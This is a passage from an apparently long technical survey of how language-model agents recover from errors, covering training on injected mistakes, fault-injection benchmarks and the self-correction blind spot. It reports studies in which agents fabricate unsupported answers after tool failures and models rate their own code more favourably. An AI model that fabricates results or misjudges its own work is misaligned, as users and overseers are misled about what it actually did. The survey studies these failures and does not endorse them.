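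Researchers also disagreed about how much harm exposure bias does. If errors compound, text should get steadily worse as the model writes more. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) tested this by measuring the quality, diversity and consistency of generated text, and also ran a human evaluation. The mismatch between training and generation did make the text worse, but the effect was limited and did not grow with the length of the prefix. The paper attributes this to *self-recovery*, the ability of language models to return to reasonable text after a distorted prefix. In terms of the table above, the error rate would be only a little higher after a mistake than before it.

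The language models of 2019 were much weaker than current ones, so the size of the loss is weak evidence about models today. Self-recovery is also not enough for an agent. A generator can write a clumsy sentence and then a good one and still produce acceptable text, but an agent that wrongly enters "Seattle" as the destination will book the wrong flight even if it fills in the remaining fields perfectly.

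### Training language models to correct themselves

Large language models made it possible to train on correction directly, by fine-tuning on records in which a wrong answer precedes a right one. If the records are fixed in advance, covariate shift returns in a new form, because the model's own wrong answers may differ from those in the records.

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) describe a case of this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. A model answers a problem and then makes a second attempt, with no outside feedback about whether the first was right. They fine-tuned models on recorded pairs of attempts, then tested correction on a fixed set of first attempts from the initial model and on first attempts from the model in training. As training went on, correction improved on the fixed attempts and got worse on the model's own. Fine-tuning had changed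 the first attempts, so the model had practised on mistakes that it no longer made. The models also often learned to repeat the first answer with little or no change, a separate problem that does not depend on where the errors come from.

Their method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on the current model's own attempts. The first stage trains the second attempt while keeping the first close to what the initial model would write, so that the model doesn't learn to just repeat its first attempt. The second stage trains both attempts and adds a bonus when the second improves on the first. Like DAgger, SCoRe keeps updating the states that the model learns from. But it has no expert to supply corrections, only a reward for a correct answer, so the model has to find the corrections itself.

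### Errors that breed errors

The copied bit is a simple case of an error that persists because later outputs build on it. Language models may also become more likely to make new mistakes when their own history contains earlier ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call this effect *self-conditioning* and test for it in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*.

The experimenters gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. At every turn, the model received some of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task needs no planning and hardly any knowledge, so it mostly tests whether the model can keep carrying out simple steps. The experimenters counted an update as correct if the model added the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong.

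In one study, accuracy fell over many turns, but this could have been due to the length of the context alone. To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at the same late turn for each share. A history without errors shows the effect of length, and any further drop comes from the errors. Accuracy was lower the more wrong answers the history contained. Larger models were also affected, while models that reasoned at length before each answer largely avoided the effect.

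For the theory, this means that the error rate can depend on earlier errors, which distinguishes the rows of the table above. The experiment is also a good argument for injection, because only an experimenter who writes the history can vary the number of errors while keeping everything else the same. In ordinary runs, a history with many errors usually comes from a hard problem or a weak model. But because all the errors were artificial, the experiment shows only that models do worse after wrong answers attributed to them. It doesn't show whether they would do equally badly after their own wrong answers.

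### Student and teacher states in agent training

A close descendant of DAgger is used to train language-model agents. In *distillation*, a student model learns to match the token probabilities of a teacher model. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the student and teacher started as the same model, but only the teacher received written guidance on how to solve the tasks, so the student had to learn to solve them without it.

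They trained one version of the student on each of the four combinations of history source and action source:

| History from | Current action from | Closest older method | WebShop success, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Teacher | Behaviour cloning | 75.6% |
| Student | Teacher | DAgger | 79.4% |
| Teacher | Student | No close match | 76.0% |
| Student | Student | Fully on-policy distillation | 67.9% |

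Training on student histories with teacher actions gave the highest success rate in 10 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Training on student text for both histories and actions came last among the four methods in all 12, although it should have come first if being on-policy were all that mattered.

Gao and colleagues attribute the advantage of student histories to the larger number of errors in them. For Qwen3-8B, 85.0% of student histories contained an uncorrected error, compared with 19.1% of teacher histories. The teacher recognised these errors less often in student histories (77.1% against 90.2%), but once it had recognised one, it took a suitable corrective step about equally often in both. Multiplying these rates shows that the teacher recognised an error and took a suitable corrective step in about 54 of every 100 training examples with student histories, against about 14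 with teacher histories.

The poor result for fully on-policy training also fits the theory. DAgger assumes that the expert can choose its own action in the learner's state. When the student has written half of an action, the teacher can only continue it. These continuations were appropriate much less often, so they gave the student fewer good corrections to learn from.

Gao and colleagues tested recovery by having all four versions of Qwen3-14B continue from the initial model's faulty histories. The version trained on student histories with teacher actions had the highest rates of error correction and task completion. The two versions trained on teacher histories had outperformed the fully on-policy version in ordinary tests, but they completed about as many tasks as it did when starting from the faulty histories.

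As covariate shift predicts, good performance from the start of a task didn't carry over to states that follow mistakes. The result also suggests that exposure to mistakes isn't enough, because the fully on-policy student had seen them too, but without the full corrections. However, the initial model also supplied the student histories for the first round of training, so the best version may be particularly good at handling that model's mistakes. The test doesn't measure how it handles the mistakes it makes after training.

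Gao and colleagues found that mixtures of all four kinds of data did better than the best single kind, and that delaying the fully on-policy data to later rounds helped further, so they don't conclude that training should be fully on-policy throughout. In later rounds the student presumably makes fewer mistakes, and its half-written actions are easier for the teacher to complete.

### Synthetic recovery contexts

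Running an agent to collect its mistakes is expensive, so some developers write mistakes into the training data instead. Chen and Yuille insert a wrong action and its correction into an expert's history and keep the expert's next action as the target. The model learns to carry on normally after a mistake that has already been corrected in the history.

They measured the effect by leaving these contexts out. On StableToolBench, a tool-use benchmark, the accuracy of Qwen3.5-2B hardly changed on the standard tasks (89.2% without the contexts, 90.9% with them). On altered versions of the tasks, such as those with renamed tools, accuracy was 78.5% without the contexts and 85.5% with them. Gemma3-4B showed a similar difference. So injected errors can make an agent more robust, even if it would never have made them itself. However, these figures don't measure recovery, because the correction is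 already in the history and the model never has to find or repair anything.

The rest of Chen and Yuille's method also challenges the view that an agent needs to train on its own states, because it samples the model's likely mistakes only in states from the expert's runs. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer, the method raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate to 41.4%, from 21.7% with plain imitation. Reinforcement learning on the model's own complete runs reached 40.0%, a difference within the spread between training runs, and took far more computation per training step. Chen and Yuille accept that their method can't discover states that only the model's own behaviour leads to, and they expect reinforcement learning to keep an advantage on tasks that depend on such states.

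### From training to testing

The same mathematics applies when researchers test an agent. A recovery rate is an average over the states the test puts the agent in. In ordinary use, the agent's behaviour determines which states follow an error and how often each occurs. In a test with injected errors, the experimenter determines both, and may choose states that the agent would almost never reach on its own.

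Good performance in ordinary use is little evidence that an agent handles such states well. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of the steps in its own runs. States that make up 20% of all steps can have an error rate of at most 5%, because a higher rate would push the total above 1%. But states that make up 1% of steps or less could have any error rate from 0% to 100%. The misplaced "Seattle" leads policy B into states this rare.

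The inference also fails in the other direction. If policy B corrects every injected "Seattle", that is good evidence that it can recover from that error, but weak evidence that it can recover from its own mistakes, which might involve dates or fares. DAgger's guarantee doesn't support this inference, because it covers only the learner's own states.

Injected states could plausibly be easier or harder than the states the agent reaches on its own, and the theory doesn't settle which. Its bounds limit how much a mistake can reduce performance in the worst case, but they don't compare the difficulty of different sets of unfamiliar states.

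Injected states could be harder because the agent has had less practice in them. Gao and colleagues trained students on teacher histories, and the students had this problem when continuing from faulty histories. An inserted sentence can also clash with the reasoning around it, so the agent may have to make sense of a history that no real run would produce.

They could also be easier, because the agent may not share the confusion behind the mistake. Policy B presumably reads the form correctly, which it must do to spot the misplaced "Seattle" on the next screenshot.

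The experiments on language models don't show which of these arguments is right. Kumar and colleagues found that a model got worse at correcting its own mistakes while it got better at correcting a fixed set. But the model had trained on mistakes like those in the fixed set, so familiarity may explain the difference, and the fixed mistakes had once been typical of the same model. Sinha and colleagues varied the number of errors but not who made them. A direct comparison would give the same policy its own errors and injected ones at the same point of the same task, with the same damage to repair.

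## Whether injected faults resemble the mistakes agents make

Software engineers asked whether planted faults can substitute for real ones long before anyone tested language-model agents. They plant bugs in a program to measure how well its tests catch them, or in one component to see whether the rest of the system keeps working. Both practices assume that planted bugs are similar enough to the ones programmers write by accident.

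### Planted bugs in ordinary software

In *mutation testing*, a tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". A set of tests that catches most of these altered copies, called *mutants*, is supposed to be good at catching real bugs too. René Just and colleagues checked this in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), using 357 real bugs from five open-source programs. Tests that caught more mutants tended to catch more real bugs, even after accounting for how much of the code they ran. But 27% of the real bugs had no counterpart among the mutants that standard tools produce.

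Roberto Natella and colleagues were more critical in *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (2013). They argued that the bugs in released software are mostly ones that testing missed, so a planted bug represents them only if it would also survive testing. In more than 3.8 million experiments on three systems, the existing tests consistently caught up to 72% of the planted bugs. Natella and colleagues proposed removing such bugs before running an experiment.

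These findings are compatible, because planted bugs can help to compare two sets of tests even if many are too easily caught to represent the bugs that remain in released software. Injected errors might likewise rank agents correctly and still give the wrong recovery rate. Natella and colleagues' filter also has a parallel in agents. An agent that checks the page after each action will fix its obvious slips straight away, so the errors that go on to cause damage are mostly ones it tends to miss. Injecting obvious slips therefore tests the agent on errors that rarely cause it trouble.

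### What agent studies inject

Many agent studies inject external faults, which are easy to produce because a program can intercept a tool call and return an error instead of the result. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, include such faults in a set of twelve reliability metrics. They run all the tasks normally, run them again with faults such as timeouts and error responses, and compare the agent's accuracy in the two conditions:

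$$R_{\text{fault}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\ 1\right).$$

This ratio is not a recovery rate, because it depends on how often the experimenter injects faults as well as on how well the agent recovers. Suppose an agent normally completes 60% of tasks. If the experimenter injects faults into a random fifth of its runs and it never recovers, its accuracy falls to 48% and the ratio is 0.8. The ratio is also 0.8 if the experimenter injects faults into every run and the agent recovers in 80% of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

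The injection program also determines whether retrying works. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) describes a program that randomly selects which tool calls return a fault. In the main experiments, 15–20% of calls fail, so an agent that simply repeated a failed call once would succeed about 80–85% of the time. One type of agent, which alternates reasoning with actions, recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%). A more elaborate type that also writes reflections on its failures recovered from 35 of 52 (67.3%). We can't tell from these numbers how much recovery took more than a retry.

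Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, set explicit retry rules for nine types of fault. A timeout clears with a probability of 50% on each retry, so an agent that is willing to retry three times will get past 87.5% of timeouts. A permission error never clears, however often the agent retries. They tested four agents on 30 tasks with files, databases and a local web server, and sorted the final answers into correct answers, fabrications (wrong or unsupported values stated as fact) and honest failures. These are some of the results, averaged over the four agents:

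| Injected fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Incomplete result | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

These agents would have a recovery rate of 60% on a benchmark made only of timeouts and less than 7% on one made only of permission errors. Not every fault fits every task, so the rows don't cover exactly the same tasks. The rate for incomplete results is probably too high, because this fault didn't change the tool's output in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired.

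None of these faults is a reasoning or planning error. Incomplete results, which are silent tool errors, come closest. In one case, a truncated read returned half the rows of a table and an agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. In 91% of runs with incomplete or malformed results, agents repeated the faulty call at most once. Agents mostly didn't notice that anything was wrong.

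Even so, the agent in that example had a sound plan and bad data. When Kaynar and colleagues removed the agents' written reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. This suggests that reasoning gives an agent a chance to notice bad data. Reasoning may help less with a planning error, which comes from the reasoning itself.

### Comparing injected faults with real ones

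Few researchers have run the same agents on injected and real faults. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) did this for agents that diagnose faults in data pipelines, the chains of programs that turn raw records into reports. The agent sees a symptom, such as a wrong revenue figure, and has to find the table or code that caused it. Most of the faults were injected, for example by renaming a column or duplicating records. The others came from real incidents whose fixes had been published.

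Kwok and colleagues measured how far the two mixes of faults differ with the *total-variation distance*. If $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ are the shares of fault type $x$ in the two sets, the distance is

$$d(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|.$$

Suppose 70% of an agent's own errors are misread forms and 30% are wrong dates, while an experimenter injects equal numbers of each. The distance between the two mixes is 0.2, because a fifth of the injected errors would have to change type for the mixes to match. The distance is 0 when the mixes are identical and 1 when they have no error type in common.

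The distance between injected and real faults was 1.0. In nearly all the real incidents, the logic didn't match what the analyst had intended but raised no error. The injected faults were mostly structural, and some raised errors. Reweighting can correct for a different mix of the same faults, but not for a type that one set lacks altogether. The distance also depends on how finely the faults are divided. If Kwok and colleagues had merged some of their categories, it would have fallen or stayed the same.

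Despite this difference, three models ranked in the same order on both sets. GPT-5 found the cause of 43% of the injected faults and 70% of the real ones, compared with 19% and 45% for GPT-5-mini and 11% and 10% for GPT-4o-mini. This is weak evidence that tests with injected faults rank agents correctly. There were only ten real incidents, and three models would rank in the same order by chance one time in six. These models also differ so much in general ability that almost any test would probably rank them this way.

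Kwok and colleagues then tried 40 real incidents with three newer models, and the order again stayed the same:

| Model | Correct on injected faults | Correct on real incidents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41.4% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5% | 0.0% |

The injected faults ranked the models correctly but did not predict their success rates on real incidents. DeepSeek V4 Flash diagnosed about two in five injected faults but only two of 40 real incidents, so its injected rate was 36 points too high. GPT-5.6 Sol's injected rate was 29 points too low. Some of the difference may come from the databases, because the injected set covered a wider range of them.

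The agents in these experiments were looking for faults in someone else's pipeline, so the results don't directly show how injected agent errors compare with an agent's own. They do show that the mix of faults can mislead, because the error message from an injected fault sometimes gave away the answer. In a pilot with renamed columns, GPT-5 named the right cause every time, but in 92% of runs it had inspected less than half of the evidence that linked the cause to the symptom. On the main set of injected faults, all 75 correct answers with this little support came from cases with an explicit error. For the 105 correct answers on silent faults, the agent had always inspected at least half of this evidence. If real incidents are mostly silent, tests with injected faults will overstate the ability of an agent that has learned to read error messages.

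### Traces of the injection

An injected error can also leave traces that a natural error wouldn't. In the flight task, suppose an experimenter changes the destination from "Boston" to "Seattle" but leaves the preceding reasoning unchanged. In the edited history, the agent states that it will enter Boston and then enters Seattle. A short program with no information about flights would find every such error by comparing each action with the sentence before it. An agent could find them the same way, and its recovery rate would then partly measure how well it spots the edit.

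Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, tested their own injected errors for this problem. *CatchBench* measures how well programs and language models find faults in the records of agent runs. Zhao and colleagues accept an injected set as evidence only if it meets five conditions:

1. The fault corresponds to a documented kind of failure.
2. No simple program can find it just from how it was constructed.
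3. Runs with and without injected faults are otherwise statistically similar.
4. The labels don't depend on the methods being tested.
5. People have confirmed that the faults are real.

One set consisted of records of coding agents, edited so that a step appeared to use an outdated version of a file or lacked a link to an earlier step it needed. The edits broke a pattern that all the original records followed. A program that checked only for this pattern found the faults perfectly, so the set failed the second condition.

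For another set, Zhao and colleagues changed a value in a tool call and rebuilt the links between steps from the edited record, which removed the telltale pattern. Their checks then found no trace of the edit in the faults with missing links, but the researchers couldn't show that the checks were sensitive enough to find one. Only 6 of the 660 runs contained a suitable place to inject the outdated-value faults. The researchers therefore left the first three conditions undecided. People hadn't validated either set, and the researchers give no weight to the results from either.

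A similar flaw turned up in a part of the benchmark that doesn't involve agent runs, where the task is to identify the tools an agent doesn't need. In data from one source, the needed tool was always listed first. A rule that flagged every tool after the first found all 510 unneeded tools with no false alarms, without using any information about what the tools did. A language model also scored almost perfectly on this source (0.990 on a scale from 0 to 1), compared with 0.362 to 0.744 on sources where other language models had supplied the labels. We don't know whether the model used the order of the tools, but because it could have, its score doesn't establish that it understood them.

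Researchers who inject errors into agent histories could run the same kind of check by collecting injected and natural errors of the same type, removing the labels and testing whether a classifier can tell them apart. If it can, the two sets differ, and an agent may be responding to that difference. A failure to separate them is harder to interpret, as Zhao and colleagues found, because the classifier may be too weak.

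A weaker check is to convert each run into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts on similar subjects close together, and see whether injected and natural failures form separate clusters. Even if they mix completely, one kind may still be harder to recover from. For example, a history that puts "Seattle" in the departure field and one that puts it in the destination field differ by a single word, so their embeddings would be almost identical even though only one contains an error.

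### The wording and placement of an error

Kaynar and colleagues argue that researchers need real errors from an operating system or server because canned error messages differ from them. In their tests, an agent that tries to open a protected file gets a permission error from the operating system. But at most three of their nine fault types come from a real system. For the others, a program returns the message that the real component would have given, such as SQLite's "database is locked". They never ran the same fault with both a real and a canned message, so we don't know how much the difference matters.

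One experiment tested whether the content of a fault matters when everything else stays the same. At the same point in the same tasks, a tool returned either a misleading partial result or a message that the data was unavailable. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs with the partial result and 16.0% with the message. The size of the effect varied widely between models: DeepSeek-V4 fabricated an answer in 25% of runs with the partial result and in none with the message, while for Llama-3.1-8B the rates were 37% and 33%.

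An error's place in the conversation can matter as much as its content. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) gave 13 open-weight models the same error messages in different parts of the conversation. Some errors were temporary, so the right response was to repeat the call. Some required the model to change a value named in the message. Others couldn't be fixed, and the model had to stop and tell the user.

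When a temporary error appeared in the tool's result, where errors normally appear, five of the first six models tested repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. Woo and colleagues then deleted the failed call and its result and described the failure in a note added to the user's message. With this change, the same five models almost always responded correctly to temporary and fixable errors, even when the note gave no advice on what to do.

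The note had the opposite effect on some models when the error couldn't be fixed. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 95% of these cases when the error came in the tool's result. When the failed call was replaced with a note that retrying wouldn't help, it stopped in only 2%. When the failed call stayed in the history and the same note followed in a new user message, the model stopped every time. Adding "Do not call any tool again." to the replacement note made no difference for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which stopped in 0 of 60 cases.

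These results show that where an experimenter puts an injected error can change a model from one that nearly always stops to one that almost never does. The effects may be smaller in other conditions, because the models always took their most probable next token and most of the scenarios were synthetic. However, Woo and colleagues also tested two models on errors injected into histories from real coding sessions. Keeping the failed call and adding a note with advice in a new user message raised the share of correct responses by 34 percentage points over the unaltered conversation. Part of that gain comes from the note's advice on what to do next.

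The same project produced indirect evidence about whether injected errors are worded like real ones. Woo and colleagues wrote a program that classifies errors and gives advice on them, using rules based on the messages that common programming languages, libraries and protocols produce. They ran it on *ToolMaze*, a benchmark of injected tool failures that they had not looked at while writing the rules. The program gave the right advice for 29.8% of the explicit errors, the wrong advice for 3.9% and none for the rest. The low figure may mean that the benchmark's messages don't read much like real ones, but it may also reflect ambiguous errors, such as a missing file, for which the program gives no advice.

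### Frequency, appearance and consequences

Injected errors can resemble natural ones in how often each kind occurs, how they look to the agent, and how they affect the rest of the run. A set of errors can be realistic in one of these respects but not in the others.

*Aegis* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 9,533 failed runs of systems in which several language-model agents work together. Kong and colleagues started with successful runs and had a language model introduce errors, either by changing what an agent was told or by replacing what it wrote. The errors belong to 14 types that other researchers had identified in more than 150 natural failures, including withholding information from another agent and skipping a necessary check. The language model also fitted each error to the task, so a coding agent might write an infinite loop and a maths agent might make a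 plausible but wrong calculation.

The types of error are therefore realistic, and individual errors may look realistic too. But the frequencies of the errors are unrealistic, because a preset plan determines which agent makes which error. The errors also occur only in tasks that the system had solved, whereas natural failures are probably more common in harder tasks.

Kong and colleagues also selected errors by their consequences, keeping a run only if the injected error made it fail. If they injected errors into 100 runs and the system recovered in 60, the dataset would contain only the other 40. This suits their purpose, which is to train models to identify the agent responsible for a failure. But a test of recovery based on these runs would include only errors that one system had already failed to recover from, so it would probably underestimate the recovery rate.

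A fault's consequences also depend on what the experimenter lets the agent repair. In the main experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, agents couldn't change the permissions of a protected file. When agents could change them, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers after permission errors rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. The fault, its message and its frequency were the same in both conditions. If real users let their agents change permissions, the main experiments greatly underestimate how often DeepSeek-V4 would recover.

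How closely injected faults must resemble an agent's own mistakes depends on what the experiment is meant to show. If it tests whether an agent can reverse a duplicate payment once someone has pointed it out, the payment has to behave as it would in a real account, but how often the agent pays twice doesn't matter. If the agent has to find the payment by itself, the history must also look as it would after a real mistake, without traces of the edit. Estimating how often the agent recovers in ordinary use also requires mistakes to occur at realistic frequencies, which have to come from the agent's own runs.

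## Whether models notice their own errors less often than injected ones

An agent that doesn't notice a mistake can fix it only by accident. Tests with injected mistakes will therefore make agents look better at recovery than they are if agents notice injected mistakes more often than their own, and worse if the reverse is true. There are reasonable arguments for both possibilities.

### Two opposite predictions

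An agent that has misread a form may have trouble noticing its mistake, because it still holds the belief that caused the mistake when it checks the form. This argument assumes that mistakes come from stable misunderstandings. If the sampler happened to pick an improbable token, a second look would usually reveal the mistake.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose one airline page in ten has a confusing layout that the agent misreads 90% of the time, and it misreads the other pages 1% of the time. It checks its work by rereading the page, with the same chances of misreading it. About 91% of its own mistakes happen on confusing pages, and it notices only 18% of its mistakes overall. If an experimenter injects the same mistake on randomly chosen pages, the agent notices 90% of them. The gap comes entirely from where the mistakes occur, and it would disappear if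 the agent misread every page equally often.

An injected mistake may instead be harder to notice because the experimenter has written it as a fluent, confident step, with nothing in the history to hint at it. An agent that is unsure may hedge, mention another option or give a reason that doesn't quite fit its action, and any of these could prompt it to look again. Real mistakes don't always leave such hints, though, and injected ones sometimes contain them. When Wu and colleagues tried prompting language models to write errors for their training data, the models often wrote openly that they were making a mistake.

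Neither argument requires the agent to know who made the mistake. A language model's next-token probabilities depend on the text in its context, so they are the same whether the model wrote an error or an experimenter inserted it, provided the error and the rest of the context are identical. (The contexts can differ when a provider removes the model's hidden reasoning from the history, because the replayed agent then lacks text that the original agent had.) So if models respond differently to their own errors and injected ones, the cause must be a difference in the text, such as the wording of the error, the point at which it occurs or the message role it appears in.

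### The same error in two roles

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models respond differently to an error in the user's turn than to the same error in their own. A model that leaves an error uncorrected may lack the knowledge to find it, or may have that knowledge and not use it. To separate these explanations, Tsui gave models the same error in two conditions. In the external condition, the user's message contains the question and a wrong answer, and the model replies in a new turn. In the internal condition, the wrong answer is a prefill in the model's own turn. In one example, a model corrected the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 when the user made it, but ended its turn without comment when the claim was in its own turn.

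The benchmark has three datasets. SCLI5 pairs 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, with obviously wrong answers. For GSM8K-SC, GPT-4.1 introduced one mistake into each of 1,313 worked solutions to school maths problems. The mistakes were in understanding the problem, planning the solution or carrying it out. PRM800K-SC contains 448 harder maths problems with faulty solutions that a language model produced while trying to solve them.

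Tsui tested 14 open-weight models that answer without a long stretch of reasoning first. Another language model judged whether they reached the correct final answer, so the scores measure correction and not just noticing. These are the averages over the 14 models:

| Dataset | Error in the user's turn | Error in the model's turn | Model's turn, with "Wait" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
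| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The *self-correction blind spot* is the share of corrections that a model loses when the error moves from the user's turn to its own. If $A_{\text{user}}$ and $A_{\text{model}}$ are its accuracies in the two conditions,

$$B = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{model}}}{A_{\text{user}}}.$$

On GSM8K-SC, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer in 65.2% of cases when the error was in the user's turn and in 1.9% when the error was in its own turn. Its blind spot is therefore $B = 1 - 0.019/0.652 = 0.971$. Tsui sets $B$ to 0 if the model corrects no errors in the user's turn.

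Because $B$ is a proportion, it can be large even when the absolute loss in accuracy is small. On PRM800K-SC, the same model's accuracy fell from 18.1% to 2.0%. That is a blind spot of 89%, but a loss of only 16 percentage points, compared with 63 points on GSM8K-SC.

The average blind spot was 64.5%, but it varied widely between models. When the trivial errors in SCLI5 appeared in the models' own turns, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of them, while Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off corrected one of 286. Tsui also tested two closed models that accepted prefill, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, and found average blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

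The two conditions differ in more than role. When the error is in the user's turn, the model starts a new turn and may take the message as a request to check the answer. When the error is in its own turn, the model is partway through a reply that may already look complete. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate role from position in the conversation, and limits the claims to "conversational role" rather than authorship.

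### What makes the blind spot smaller

Adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no training for this. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models must therefore have been able to correct many of the errors they had left alone. But every answer in the benchmark is wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

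Tsui looked for a cause in the example answers that developers use to fine-tune models. In the datasets for non-reasoning models, the typical example contained no words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two datasets generated by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 such words per example. A model trained on few examples of corrections partway through an answer may not correct its own answers that way.

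To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from a reasoning dataset. The blind spot shrank by 76.0%. On GSM8K-SC, accuracy after an error in the model's own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, while accuracy after an error in the user's turn fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. Both changes make the blind spot smaller, but the rise accounts for most of the reduction. Over 98% of the examples weren't about maths, so the model probably learned a general habit of correcting itself rather than more maths.

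Reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, had a small or negative blind spot. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B corrected 91.6% of GSM8K-SC errors in its own turn and 88.9% in the user's, a blind spot of about −3%. Qwen3-14B can run with or without reasoning. Its average accuracy after errors in its own turn was 11.7% without reasoning, 84.3% with reasoning, and 86.8% without reasoning but with "Wait" added. One exception was the smaller DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which had a blind spot of 49% on the trivial questions.

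### Explaining the blind spot inside the model

Tsui also looked for the effect of role in the models' *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of each error in both conditions and took the average difference. This difference is a direction in activation space that represents the change of role. Tsui then left the error in the model's turn and shifted the activations towards their values for the user's turn.

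On GSM8K-SC, shifting Llama-3.1-8B's activations along the role direction raised its accuracy from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a shift of the same size in a random direction had no effect. A larger shift along the role direction gave 31.4%, less than half of the 65.2% that the model reached when the error was in the user's turn. "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so there seem to be at least two ways to get a model to correct itself. Tsui has tested the role direction in only two models, both with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

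A more ambitious account comes from Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*. They describe how a small disturbance in a model's internal state grows or shrinks as the model generates text. Its growth depends on a number $\rho$, the spectral radius of a matrix. If $\rho$ is below 1, repeated application of the matrix makes every disturbance fade. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has a blind spot exactly when $\rho \geq 1$, because its own errors then persist. They also claim that a word such as "Wait" restores correction exactly when its strength $\kappa$, which lies between 0 and 1, satisfies

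$$\kappa > \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

The two claims are inconsistent. If $\rho = 1.5$, the model has a blind spot and the threshold is −0.2. Every word has a strength of at least 0, so any word would remove the blind spot. The proof also derives the condition with the opposite inequality, then reverses it without a valid reason.

A more basic problem is that Petrova and Vejsiu treat an external error as text that the model reads, and the model's own error as a disturbance of its internal state. A language model reads its own earlier tokens from the context just as it reads the user's. Tsui supplied both kinds of error as text, so the distinction can't explain the blind spot in those experiments. Petrova and Vejsiu report that their predictions match measured blind spots with a typical error of 3.2%, but a close fit doesn't resolve this problem.

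### Supplied errors and a model's own errors

The errors in both conditions came from the benchmark, so the 64.5% blind spot compares two roles for a supplied error rather than on-policy with off-policy errors. Even the natural errors in PRM800K-SC came from a different model, and Tsui didn't measure how probable any of the errors were for the models under test.

Tsui separately tested models on their own errors, using two existing collections of faulty answers. The models had left all of these errors uncorrected, so their accuracy in the original condition is zero by construction. This makes the formula uninformative, because $1 - 0/A_{\text{user}}$ equals 1 whether the model catches 5% or 95% of the errors in the user's turn.

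Tsui instead reports the share of a model's own errors that it corrected when they appeared in the user's turn. This ranged from 4.3% to 10.8% across models and collections. The samples contained between 76 and 274 errors, so the individual figures are imprecise. The model was able to correct at least this share of the errors. The rest are ambiguous, because the model may have lacked the knowledge to correct them, or may have had it and failed to use it even when the errors were in the user's turn.

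These shares are much lower than those for injected errors in the same role. Qwen2.5-7B corrected 89.5% of the GSM8K-SC errors in the user's turn, but only 6.4% of its own errors from one of the collections. Leaving out the olympiad-level problems raised the second figure only to 12.5%. We would expect this difference if models check their work using the same beliefs that caused the errors. But the comparison can't separate this explanation from problem difficulty, because the remaining problems may still be harder than school maths and a model's own errors cluster on problems it can't solve.

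Tsui argues for injecting errors because of this ambiguity. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes and corrects none of them. It may have been unable to solve any of the problems, in which case moving the mistakes to another role or adding "Wait" would make no difference. If the model corrects an injected error in the user's turn, it has the knowledge to do so, and missing knowledge can't explain a failure to correct the identical error in its own turn.

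The argument shows that models sometimes fail to use what they know, but not how often this happens in practice. Models can mostly fix the injected errors, and they may not be able to fix their own. Tsui likewise describes the size of the blind spot as a property of the controlled design, not an estimate of how often deployed models fail to correct themselves.

### The same role with different producers

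To test whether it matters who produced an error, an experimenter has to keep the role fixed and change the producer. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) came close to this with code. They had models write patches for real software issues from SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, so the errors in the faulty patches were natural. They then had models rate the patches for correctness from 0 to 10, and ran the benchmark's tests to find out which patches worked.

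Khullar and colleagues used the *AUROC* to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. A model that guessed at random would score 0.5, and a perfect judge would score 1.

| Rater | Patches by | Where the patch appeared | AUROC |
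|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | User's turn, in a fresh context | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | An earlier turn of the rater's | 0.92 |
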